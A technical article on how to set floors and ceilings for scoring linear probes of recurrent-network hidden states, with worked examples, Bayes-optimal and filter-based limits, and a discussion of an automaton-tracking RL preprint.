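# Upper bounds for linear probes of state in recurrent neural networks

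## What a probe of a recurrent network measures

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Anything the network retains about earlier items must be in that vector. To test what the vector contains with a linear probe, a researcher freezes the trained network, records its vectors, and fits a linear classifier or linear regression to predict a known quantity from them. If the predictions are accurate on sequences not used for fitting, the vector contains that quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

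A probe's score is hard to interpret alone. It needs to be compared with a floor, the score expected without any learned information about the quantity being probed, and a ceiling, the highest score a probe could have reached. A floor is fairly easy to find, but a ceiling is harder because several numbers can serve as one, and they may differ.

### Hidden state and task state

The update of a recurrent network has the form

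```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)
```

where x_t is the input at step t, h_{t-1} is the vector left over from the previous step, and f is a function whose weights training adjusts. In the simplest version f is a single layer, h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b). A gated recurrent unit (GRU) first computes a candidate vector c_t in much the same way and then blends it with the old one, entry by entry: h_t = z_t · h_{t-1} + (1 − z_t) · c_t. Each entry of the gate z_t lies between 0 and 1. Where it is close to 1 the old value survives almost untouched, which helps the network hold on to something over many steps.

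The hidden state is the vector h_t, whereas the task state is the true state of the environment or automaton that produces the sequence. The experimenter knows the task state, but the network does not receive it. In a parity task, for example, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the task state is whether the count of 1s so far is even or odd. In a modulo-3 counter, the task state is the remainder when the bits so far, read as a binary number, are divided by 3, so each new bit x changes the state from q to (2q + x) mod 3. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the parity states are odd, odd, even, odd, and the counter states are 1, 2, 2, 2.

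Both tasks are finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) treats the hidden state of a recurrent network as the counterpart of an automaton's state, since in both cases the current state and the next input together determine the next state. However, parity has only two states, while a GRU with 128 units has a vector of 128 real numbers that can differ after every history. Two histories that both leave the count even will usually produce different vectors. A linear probe tests whether a flat boundary separates all the "even" vectors from all the "odd" ones.

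### Fitting the probe and scoring it

The experimenter collects data by running the network and the automaton on the same sequences and storing the hidden state h_t and the task state q_t at every step. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For each possible task state, the probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of h_t plus a constant, and it predicts the state with the largest result. For a 128-unit GRU and the modulo-3 counter, the probe has 3 × 128 + 3 = 387 parameters, usually fitted by logistic regression.

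No weighted sum of the raw input bits gives the parity of a string longer than one bit. A linear probe therefore cannot compute parity from the input on its own, so if it can read parity from h_t, the recurrent network must have done most of the computation.

The experimenter then scores the probe on held-out episodes, where an episode is one complete sequence. Splitting the data by single time steps would be a mistake, because neighbouring vectors in an episode share nearly all their history, so the fitting data would contain close copies of the test data.

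When the task state is discrete, the basic score is accuracy, the share of held-out steps at which the probe predicts the correct state. For a continuous quantity, such as a position, the basic score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared error to the summed squared error of always predicting the mean. In an example of the continuous case, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) fits one least-squares probe for each coordinate of a simulator's state and computes its metrics on a held-out 20% of episodes.

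R-squared has a floor built in, since a probe that ignores the hidden state and predicts the mean gets 0. Accuracy does not. Its usual floor is majority accuracy, the score of always naming the most frequent state, and two corrected scores follow from it:

```
probe gap         = accuracy − majority accuracy
headroom recovery = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)
```

Suppose a probe of the modulo-3 counter is right at 7,000 of 10,000 held-out steps, and the counter is in its most frequent state at 4,000 of the 10,000. Accuracy is 0.70, majority accuracy is 0.40, and the probe gap is 0.30. Headroom recovery is 0.30 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, so the probe achieves half of the possible improvement over majority accuracy.

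### Why a raw score needs a floor and a ceiling

A probe with an accuracy of 0.70 beats always guessing the majority state by 20 percentage points if that state's share of the data is 0.50, but by only 5 points if its share is 0.65. In the second case, most of the 0.70 comes from the imbalance of the data.

Interpreting a probe's accuracy also requires knowing the highest accuracy possible on the task. Suppose a task has two states, and the label is flipped with probability 0.25, independently at each step, without the network observing the flips. No predictor that uses only the history can have an expected accuracy above 0.75. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore close to the best possible on this task, but it would be well below the maximum on a task where perfect accuracy is possible.

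| Majority share | Best possible score | Probe gap at 0.70 accuracy | Share of the range from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The same accuracy can therefore correspond to anything from 14% to 80% of the available range. Headroom recovery matches the last column only where the ceiling is 1.0, because its formula always uses perfect accuracy as the ceiling.

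Chance level is a common substitute for majority accuracy. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) probes frozen recurrent states for the identity of brackets that have been opened but not yet closed. There are 30 kinds of bracket, and the paper uses 1/30 as its floor. This equals majority accuracy only if all 30 kinds are equally common among the probed positions; otherwise, majority accuracy is higher and is therefore the stricter floor.

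### Where the practice came from

Researchers related the hidden vectors of recurrent networks to automaton states well before the term "probe" was in use. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted automata from trained networks, often by clustering the hidden vectors and recording which cluster followed which. In probing, the experimenter instead starts with a known state and tests whether the vectors contain it.

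Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, gave the method one of its early names, "diagnostic classifiers". They trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to work out nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), one symbol at a time. A network could do this recursively, solving each bracket separately and storing the unfinished results, or cumulatively, keeping one running total and remembering whether to add or subtract. The two methods require different numbers in memory at each step, so Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict both sets of numbers from the hidden states of their best GRU. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. They concluded that the network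 roughly follows the cumulative method.

That seems right, but the accuracy of 0.52 is harder to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues take low accuracy as a sign that the hidden state lacks the information. It could also be that 15 units cannot hold a stack of subtotals in a linearly readable form, however the network is trained. One way to find out would be to train the same architecture on the recursive values themselves and use its accuracy as a ceiling for comparison.

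Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings from about 500 regular languages (the languages that finite automata recognise). They then decoded the hidden vectors into the states of the smallest automaton for each language. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but accuracy was "in general not very high" and was lower for larger automata.

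Michalenko and colleagues' explanation is that the networks merge states. In a language of simple e-mail addresses, for example, two automaton states both match a run of the letters a to d at different places in the string, and the decoder could not separate them. Accuracy rose when they counted such states as one. Part of that rise is automatic, because a decoder with only one state left to predict is always right. They therefore used random merges as a floor for comparison.

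Four years later, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) reported better results. It examined 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages and found that logistic regression separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, did so in 74%. The two studies differ in several respects, so it is difficult to say which difference explains the better results. Training is a plausible explanation, since Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 words per language, compared with 1,000 examples in the earlier study, and trained towards perfect validation accuracy over three consecutive epochs. They also measured separability within the sample of recorded vectors, which is an easier standard than accuracy on unseen strings.

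Still, their result makes a ceiling near 1.0 believable for small automata. Richer tasks need a separate check. In the published version, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), clusters of vectors matched the true states much less closely for context-free languages, which can require unbounded memory for nested structure.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, explains that a probe score such as 87.8 is hard to judge as high or low without something to compare it with. The comparison can be a baseline, such as majority accuracy, or a "skyline", an upper bound that shows how far the probe falls short of what is possible. Researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the input rather than from the frozen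 vectors. The dedicated model is the skyline most similar to the ceilings used for recurrent networks.

Belinkov also stresses that a probe shows that information is present in the vectors, but the network may not use that information. No floor or ceiling removes this limit.

### The hidden-automaton experiment

A 2026 preprint applies these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. The preprint is about whether an agent that earns reward has also learned the state of its task. Its results come from one author's runs and have not been replicated, so they are better treated as a worked example than as settled evidence.

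Each task is a finite automaton. At every step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5; otherwise, the environment draws one uniformly at random. The symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent receives the symbols but not the state or the transition table. The only reward comes at the end of the episode, if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Training episodes last from 4 to 32 steps.

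The preprint can calculate the best achievable reward exactly because the automaton is known. For parity, this reward is 0.75, because an agent that knows the state always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it does not.

The agent in the preprint is a GRU with 128 units, trained with two algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both make an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several limited updates and is the stronger optimizer in these experiments. After training, the network is frozen and its hidden states are recorded along with the task states. A linear probe is then fitted on 70% of the episodes and scored on the other 30%.

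The probe provides information that reward cannot. On the nine tasks where the agent fell at least 25% short of the best achievable reward, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. Agents with similar shortfalls in reward could therefore have hidden states with almost no readable task state or a great deal.

Similar probe gaps can also represent different headroom recoveries when tasks have different numbers of states. Under PPO, the preprint reports a gap of 0.26 on a two-state task and 0.19 on an eleven-state counter. With two states, the majority guess is right at least half the time, so the gap can never exceed 0.50, and 0.26 is a headroom recovery of at least 0.52. With eleven states, the gap could reach 0.91. If the agent visited all eleven equally often, 0.19 would be a recovery of only 0.21. The recovery would be higher if the visits were uneven, so a report should give majority accuracy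 alongside the gap.

The automaton always starts in the same state, its transitions are deterministic given the symbol, and in the basic version of the experiment the network receives every symbol. The observed history therefore determines the task state, so the best possible accuracy is 1.0 on every task. Random symbols limit how much reward the agent can earn, but they do not lower this bound on accuracy.

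A low probe score in this setting can mean that the architecture is unable to hold the state, that training failed to put the state there, or that the hidden state contains it in a form that a linear probe misses. It cannot mean that the input lacks the necessary information. The preprint checks the architecture by training the same kind of network directly on the true state. The accuracy this network reaches, called its supervised capacity, is close to 1.0.

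## Choosing the target, the probe, the data and the floor

A supervised network's accuracy can serve as a ceiling for another network's probe score only if both numbers use the same definition of the task state, the same kind of probe and the same distribution of sequences, and the experimenter subtracts the same floor from both. A mismatch in any of these can look like a difference in what the networks have learned, so it makes sense to choose them before computing a ceiling.

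### The target

The full state of the automaton, as the experimenter defined it, may be a poor target for the probe, because an automaton can have more states than its task needs. For example, a counter might track the number of 1s modulo 4 and accept a string if the number of 1s is even. No future input can distinguish remainder 0 from remainder 2, or 1 from 3, because both states in each pair always lead to the same decision to accept or reject. Such states are called Nerode-equivalent. Merging each pair leaves a two-state parity automaton, which is the minimal automaton for this task.

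Suppose a network tracks parity perfectly and discards the rest. If the four states are equally common, majority accuracy is 0.25. A probe for the four-state target can narrow each step to two states but has to guess between them, so its expected accuracy is 0.50 and its headroom recovery is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33. With the minimal automaton as the target, the same hidden states give a recovery of 1.

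Supervised capacity does not expose the problem. A network trained directly on the four remainders can learn to count modulo 4, so the ceiling would be near 1.0, and a network that has everything its task requires would appear to fall far short. States that the automaton can never reach from its start state are harmless by comparison, since they never occur in the data.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, the hidden-automaton preprint described above, faced this problem because 153 of the automata were randomly sampled without minimisation. Of these, 33 were not minimal: 26 had unreachable states and 10 had reachable states that could be merged, with 3 automata counted in both groups. To check whether this mattered, Allchin grouped states that share the same optimal value (the best achievable chance of ending in an accepting state) and the same set of optimal actions at every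 number of remaining steps. This grouping is coarser than the full state on 28 automata and includes every merge that minimisation would make. Allchin then rescored all the networks on the groups, and no automaton changed its classification, which depends on whether average headroom recovery is below 0.5.

This is reassuring about the classification but less so about the recovery values, because a recovery could rise from 0.20 to 0.40 without crossing the threshold. The grouping is also conservative because it requires states to agree at every horizon, so it can keep distinctions that an agent with three steps left does not need. Allchin presents the grouping as a robustness check, not as the minimal representation an agent needs.

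A coarser target is not always fairer. Michalenko and colleagues probed for the states of minimal automata and merged some of them. Some future string distinguishes any two states of a minimal automaton, so the merged automaton can accept strings outside the language. Their algorithm chose the merges greedily, at each step joining the pair of states that gave the highest decoding accuracy. This is a good way to describe what a network has learned, but it makes the target depend on the network under test, so it is a poor way to set the target for a recovery score. Allchin's grouping depends only on the automaton and the rules of the environment.

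When the history does not determine the state, for example because the agent receives only a noisy signal, the target can be a belief distribution, which is the probability of each state given everything observed so far. In such tasks, even the Bayes-optimal accuracy at identifying the true state is below 1, but a network could in principle represent the belief exactly because it is a function of the observed history. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* compared beliefs with the hidden states of recurrent networks trained to estimate future reward in two associative learning tasks. The learned representations resembled beliefs, but how closely they did so depended on the number of hidden units, which did not have a matching effect on how well the networks estimated value. Representing beliefs can therefore also require more than the training objective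 does. In Allchin's basic setting, the symbols determine the state, so the belief puts all its probability on the true state and the two targets are the same.

The choice of coordinates also matters for a continuous target. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* probes for the cosine and sine of a pole's angle and reconstructs the angle from the two predictions. If the probe predicted the raw angle, its output would have to jump from 359 degrees to 0 when the pole had barely moved.

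### The probe

A linear probe can miss information that the hidden state contains if that information isn't encoded linearly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* demonstrates this with a simulated cart and pole. The experiment passes the five numbers that describe the system through a fixed nonlinear transformation, which is invertible and so loses no information. A linear probe recovers the original numbers poorly, but a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network used here as a nonlinear probe, recovers them with an R-squared of 1.

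GRUs can learn a nonlinear format through ordinary training. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 hidden units to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without error, and those with 128 units or more repeated essentially all of them. The last hidden state before the repetition must therefore contain every symbol and its position.

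Csordás and colleagues tested the expectation that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. They searched for such subspaces and replaced their contents with those from another sequence. If a subspace holds the third symbol, the network should then output the other sequence's third symbol, and its other outputs should stay the same. This worked in 100% of cases with 1,024 units, 91% with 512, 18% with 256, and at most 1% in smaller networks.

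The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, instead encode position by magnitude. Each symbol adds much the same pattern to the hidden state wherever it occurs, and the pattern's scale indicates the position. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", because reading one symbol requires first peeling away the larger contributions from other positions. Interventions based on this scheme worked in 83% of cases with 48 units and 87% with 64.

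For example, suppose a network stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single value 0.472. A linear probe on one number can assign each class only one interval. It can read the first digit, because all values that start with 4 lie between 0.4 and 0.5. But values whose second digit is 7 lie in ten separate intervals (0.07 to 0.08, 0.17 to 0.18, and so on), which no linear probe can pick out. The second digit would look mostly absent even though the value contains it exactly.

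It is unclear how much this matters for automata. The percentages above are success rates for interventions and do not translate into probe accuracies. Allchin's GRU has 128 units, a size at which reserved subspaces for single symbols failed almost entirely, though subspaces for pairs of adjacent symbols worked in 54% of cases. But the repeat task requires a network to distinguish up to 30^9 sequences, about 20 trillion, while the largest automaton in Allchin has 20 states, so a GRU has far less need to pack its information tightly. When Allchin refitted the probes as MLPs, 103 of the 106 automata with an average recovery below 0.5 stayed below it, which suggests that format explains few of the low scores.

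Preprocessing can also remove information encoded in a vector's magnitude. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) randomised the directions of sentence vectors but kept their magnitudes. A classifier could still predict sentence length with an area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.548. Randomising the magnitudes as well reduced the AUC to 0.500. The effect is small, but rescaling all hidden vectors to magnitude 1 before fitting a probe would remove it.

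Format becomes a bigger problem when the ceiling comes from another network. If that network was trained to predict the task state through a linear output layer, training pushed it to represent the state in a form that a linear probe can also read. An agent trained on reward has an output layer for actions, so nothing pushes it to make the state linearly readable beyond what choosing actions requires. If a linear probe scores 1.0 on the supervised network and 0.70 on the agent, some of the difference may be due to format. Fitting a nonlinear probe to both networks helps to separate the effect of format from that of missing information. If the difference shrinks, the agent probably held some of the state in a form that the linear probe could not use.

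If a nonlinear probe recovers the state, the network probably tracked it, but the probe may have computed it instead. For example, if a hidden state contains just the last two bits as separate entries, an MLP can compute their parity, while a linear probe cannot. In short episodes, this would look as if the network were tracking the state.

Researchers disagree about which risk is worse. According to Belinkov, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Others prefer linear probes because they are less able to solve the task themselves. A linear probe seems the better default for a recovery fraction, with an MLP as a check, so long as the agent and the ceiling are probed in the same way.

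### The data

An agent's behaviour determines how often each task state occurs. For example, in a task with two states, A and B, a probe might be right 95% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B. The agent might have learned to keep the task in A for 80% of the steps, while random play would split the steps evenly.

| Data | Share of A | Accuracy | Majority accuracy | Probe gap | Headroom recovery |
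|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| Random play | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.65 |

The network is the same in both rows. Accuracy is higher on-policy because A is the easier state to read, but majority accuracy rises more, so the probe gap and headroom recovery are both lower.

The largest possible probe gap also changes, from 0.50 under random play to 0.20 on-policy. An experimenter who measured the agent's probe gap on-policy but the ceiling under random play would report a recovery fraction of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. With on-policy data for both, the fraction is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50.

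Allchin reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each state, alongside the main score. In the example, it is 0.825 in both rows. Balanced accuracy corrects for how often each state occurs, but not for how the agent reaches it. If the agent reaches B only through one short, distinctive run of symbols, the probe could learn to recognise that run without the network tracking the state in general, and on-policy data would then overstate recovery.

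Something like this seems to have happened in the preprint. When Allchin probed the same frozen networks on random play, ten more automata fell below a recovery of 0.5, while four of the original 106 rose above it, and recovery on the modulo-5 counter fell by almost half. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so they had not simply avoided some of them. Their play differed from random play in how often they visited each state, and probably in the routes they took to reach it.

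Random play is practical because every agent and every ceiling can share the same sequences. On-policy data are better for describing what the agent represents in the situations it actually meets. Random play does not always cover a wide range of states. If an automaton has a state it can never leave, it may spend most of a long random episode there. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* addresses a similar problem by adding bursts of stronger force to its random actions, so that the pole passes through a wide range of angles and speeds.

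The ceiling and the agent's probe must also be measured on the same number and length of episodes. Allchin's probes use 60 to 150 episodes at each of three lengths, 16, 32 and 64 steps, for a total of 6,720 to 16,800 steps before the split into fitting and test data. A linear probe of 20 states from 128 hidden units has 2,580 parameters, so the smallest dataset would give it fewer than two fitting steps per parameter. Its score could be low just for lack of data, and a ceiling measured on ten times as many steps would make the agent look worse than it is.

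### The floor

Majority accuracy accounts only for how common each state is. Other floors also account for what a probe could memorise or what an untrained network retains.

One alternative is to shuffle the targets, so that each hidden state is paired at random with some other step's label, and train the probe on those. With discrete states, such a probe can learn little except to name the most frequent one, so its expected score is close to majority accuracy. Shuffling is more useful for errors in physical units, where it is otherwise unclear what a bad score looks like. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, predicted the coordinates of cities from language-model vectors and defined probe error reduction as

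```
PER = 1 − (probe error / control error)
```

where the control error is the average over ten runs with shuffled targets. A PER of 1 is a perfect reading, 0 is no better than the control, and negative values are worse than it. With a linear probe, vectors from the older model Word2Vec scored 0.498 for the coordinates of cities but −0.242 for the populations of countries. If the error is 1 − accuracy and the control simply names the majority state, PER and headroom recovery are the same quantity.

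*Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports probe error as a percentage of the control error, so lower is better. Its control probe takes the true simulator state as input, trains on shuffled targets, and is tested against the correct ones. The control uses none of the models being compared, so every model's error is divided by the same number. Errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. When two of the models received one video frame instead of three, their velocity error rose to about 130%.

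A single frame does not show velocity, so we would expect an error near 100%. The error may have exceeded 100% because the probes fitted accidental patterns, which made them worse than a nearly constant guess. A probe can fall below its floor, and a report should show the negative recovery rather than round it up to zero.

Control tasks are meant to detect when a probe memorises. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses one for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it appears. A probe cannot use grammar to predict these tags, so it has to memorise the tag for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

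A linear probe of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

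Control tasks are hard to apply to automata. An automaton with two input symbols has only two "words", and a probe can easily memorise a random label for each. An experimenter could instead assign a random label to each possible sequence of the last five bits, which gives the probe 32 labels to learn, but this exposes a weakness in the method.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that representations cannot encode random labels, so any success on the control must come from the probe. But a representation that identifies the word also provides what is needed to look up its random label. Similarly,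 a recurrent network that remembers its last five inputs well would do well on the five-bit control, which would lower the measured selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks are also unlike real language, since in them "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. It proposes altering the representation instead of the labels and measuring how much information about the target is lost. Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as proof that the property is missing. On this reading, selectivity is best used as Allchin uses it, as a warning about the probe that is reported separately from the recovery fraction.

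For recurrent networks, a more informative floor is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, probed in the same way. Even a random update mixes each input into the hidden state. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes that the engineering technique of reservoir computing relies on this mixing by running a signal through a random recurrent network and training only a model that reads the result.

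An untrained GRU has a short memory. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) set the hidden state of untrained GRU and LSTM cells to all ones and then fed them zeros. Without bias terms, the hidden state was close to zero within five steps. The gates start near 0.5, so each step keeps about half of the old value, leaving about 3% after five steps and 0.1% after ten. An untrained GRU should therefore do well if the task state is the last bit, and poorly if it is a counter that depends on the whole sequence.

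Direct tests are consistent with this. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) fitted linear probes to several kinds of untrained recurrent unit, each with ten random initialisations. The unit the paper proposes encoded the answer well on most tasks, but on a modulo-3 task the probe failed for every unit.

The untrained floor can be high on other tasks. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) used an LSTM to predict students' answers from their earlier ones. Training the full network gave AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on two versions of a dataset. Training only the output layer and leaving the recurrent weights random gave 0.79 on both, which is more than 90% of the full network's advantage over chance.

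The same reasoning applies to a model that has already been trained on something else. Allchin also tested a pretrained language model. Before any reinforcement learning, a linear probe decoded a modulo-7 counter from it with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14. Allchin therefore recommends comparing later probes of such a model with a probe of its frozen starting point instead of with chance.

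To see how much the floor can matter, suppose probes of two networks trained on a modulo-3 counter have accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60. Majority accuracy is 0.40, a probe of an untrained GRU scores 0.55, and the ceiling is 0.95.

| Floor | Recovery fraction at 0.70 | Recovery fraction at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36 |
| Untrained GRU, 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.13 |

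The better network recovers one and a half times as much as the other when the floor is majority accuracy, and three times as much when the floor is the untrained GRU. Both ratios are correct, since the first compares how much of the state is readable, whatever its source, and the second compares how much training added. Majority accuracy is the better default because it follows directly from the labels, whereas an untrained network's score varies with the random weights and has to be averaged over several initialisations. The untrained score also has to come from the same probe as the trained one, since an MLP may extract more than a linear probe from the recent inputs that a random network retains.

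## Calculating limits before training

Once an experimenter has chosen the target, probe, data and floor, some ceilings follow from theory alone. One depends on how much information the observations contain about the task state, and another on how much information a hidden state of a given size can hold. When both apply, the lower one is the limit.

### What the history contains

With its weights frozen, a recurrent network always turns the same history of inputs into the same hidden state. The hidden state can therefore carry information about the task state only by way of the history. The data-processing inequality makes this exact:

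```
I(q_t ; h_t) ≤ I(q_t ; x_1, ..., x_t)
```

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the history can lose information about the task state but cannot add any. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to sequence models in general. A model's output can carry no more information about the past than the model has kept, whether in a hidden vector or in a transformer's store of earlier tokens.

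A similar argument limits accuracy. A probe of h_t is in effect a rule for guessing the task state from the history, so it cannot beat the best rule of that kind. The best rule names the state that is most probable given the history, and its expected accuracy is the Bayes-optimal limit:

```
Bayes-optimal limit = average over histories of max_q P(q_t = q | x_1, ..., x_t)
```

This limit holds for linear and nonlinear probes and for networks of any size, but the history in the formula has to include everything the network receives. In Allchin's environment, for example, the agent sees the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how much time remains. A limit calculated from only part of this input could be too low, and a probe could then exceed it.

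The weights must also contain no information about the particular test sequences, which is another reason to use held-out episodes. Privileged information in training, such as the true task state, can help a network get closer to the limit but cannot raise it, because the network processes the test sequences without that information. The hidden state must also exclude x_{t+1}, because with that input it may predict q_t better than the limit for step t allows.

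### The forward filter

In a hidden Markov model, the task state changes with known probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state produces noisy observations with known probabilities. The forward filter calculates the belief b_t(q), the probability of each state given the history, one step at a time:

```
b_t(q) = P(x_t | q) · Σ_q' P(q | q') · b_{t-1}(q') / Z_t
```

The sum weights each transition probability by the old belief in the state it starts from, which gives a forecast for the new state. The filter then multiplies each state's forecast by the probability that this state would produce the new observation. Z_t is the sum of these products over all states, and dividing by it makes the beliefs add up to 1. If an agent's actions affect the transitions, P(q | q') also depends on the last action.

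For example, suppose the task state is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and never changes. The network receives three observations of the bit, each correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Each observation multiplies the odds of the observed value by 4. All three observations agree in 52% of sequences, which gives odds of 64 to 1 and a belief of 0.985 in the more likely value. In the other 48%, the observations split two to one, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a belief of 0.80. The Bayes-optimal limit is therefore 0.52 × 0.985 + 0.48 × 0.80 = 0.896.

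Now suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.85. Majority accuracy is 0.50.

| Ceiling | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect accuracy, 1 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bayes-optimal limit, 0.896 | 0.35 / 0.396 | 0.88 |

The probe's accuracy is 0.15 below perfect, but no method could close 0.104 of that gap using the observations. Only the remaining 0.046 could be due to the network or the probe.

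The limit also depends on the step. It is 0.80 after one observation and still 0.80 after two, because the second observation either agrees with the first or creates a tie. Pooling all three steps with equal weight gives a limit of 0.832, so a pooled accuracy of 0.85 could only result from luck or a mistake.

A network may need very little memory to reach the Bayes-optimal limit. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) use a two-state task in which the state switches at each step with probability 1 − ε and each observation is correct with probability 0.9. They point out that past observations are no help at ε = 0.5. Past observations stop improving accuracy well before ε rises to 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the filter's forecast always gives each state a probability below 0.9, or odds below 9 to 1, while a new observation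 shifts the odds by a factor of 9. The latest observation therefore always decides the guess, and the limit is exactly 0.90. An untrained GRU can probably retain its last input, so a probe of it would already reach the limit, leaving no range in which to measure recovery.

For a deterministic automaton with a known start state, such as Allchin's, the limit is 1. If a modulo-3 counter instead started in a random state that the network could not see, each new bit would only rearrange the three possibilities. The belief would stay at 1/3 for each state, so the limit would be 1/3 for a sequence of any length. But if the task state is the last bit, the first symbol determines it, so the limit is 1 from the first step even if the start state is unknown.

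A limit of 1 also does not mean that the state is easy for a network to learn. Allchin gave agents on a modulo-5 counter an extra input that showed the true state with probability β and was random noise otherwise. Raising β from 0 to 0.10 increased the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38, without any added training loss. The limit was 1 in both cases, so the extra input made the state easier to learn without making it more predictable in principle.

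### Calculating the limit in practice

If sequences are short, the experimenter can list every possible history. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) does this for networks trained on random grid walks of eight moves. With four choices at each move, there are at most 4^8 = 65,536 full-length sequences. The paper weights each network's loss on each sequence by that sequence's exact probability and compares the result with the lowest loss any predictor could have.

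For longer sequences, the experimenter can run the filter on simulated episodes and average the highest probability it assigns to any state at each step. The episodes should come from the same distribution as the probe's test data. This average is less noisy than a count of how often the filter's guess is right, because it does not depend on which state occurred.

If the task state is continuous, the sum in the filter becomes an integral that often has no exact solution. A particle filter approximates the integral with a set of sampled states. An approximate filter can perform worse than an exact one, so its score only estimates the limit, and a good network might beat that score.

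An important exception is a linear system with Gaussian noise, for which the Kalman filter is the exact counterpart of the forward filter. Suppose the task state s_t and the observation y_t follow

```
s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t + noise
y_t     = C s_t + noise
```

where u_t is a known control input. Once the filter has settled into its long-run form, it updates its estimate ŝ_t by

```
ŝ_{t+1} = A ŝ_t + B u_t + F (y_t − C ŝ_t)
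```

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and expected observations. The matrix F sets how much this difference changes the estimate, and depends on how noisy the system and the observations are.

The filter's remaining error sets an upper bound on R-squared. For example, if a fixed quantity has variance 1 and the network receives three measurements of it, each with independent noise of variance 1, the best estimate has an error variance of 1/4, so R-squared can be at most 0.75. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the Kalman filter is still the best linear filter, but a nonlinear network might do better, so the filter's R-squared is no longer an upper bound.

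### How close networks come to exact filters

*Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters* (2022) shows that a recurrent network can approximate the optimal filter's estimate to any desired accuracy over a fixed, finite time interval. This result doesn't establish whether a particular network is large enough or whether its training will find the solution, so comparisons with trained networks are more informative.

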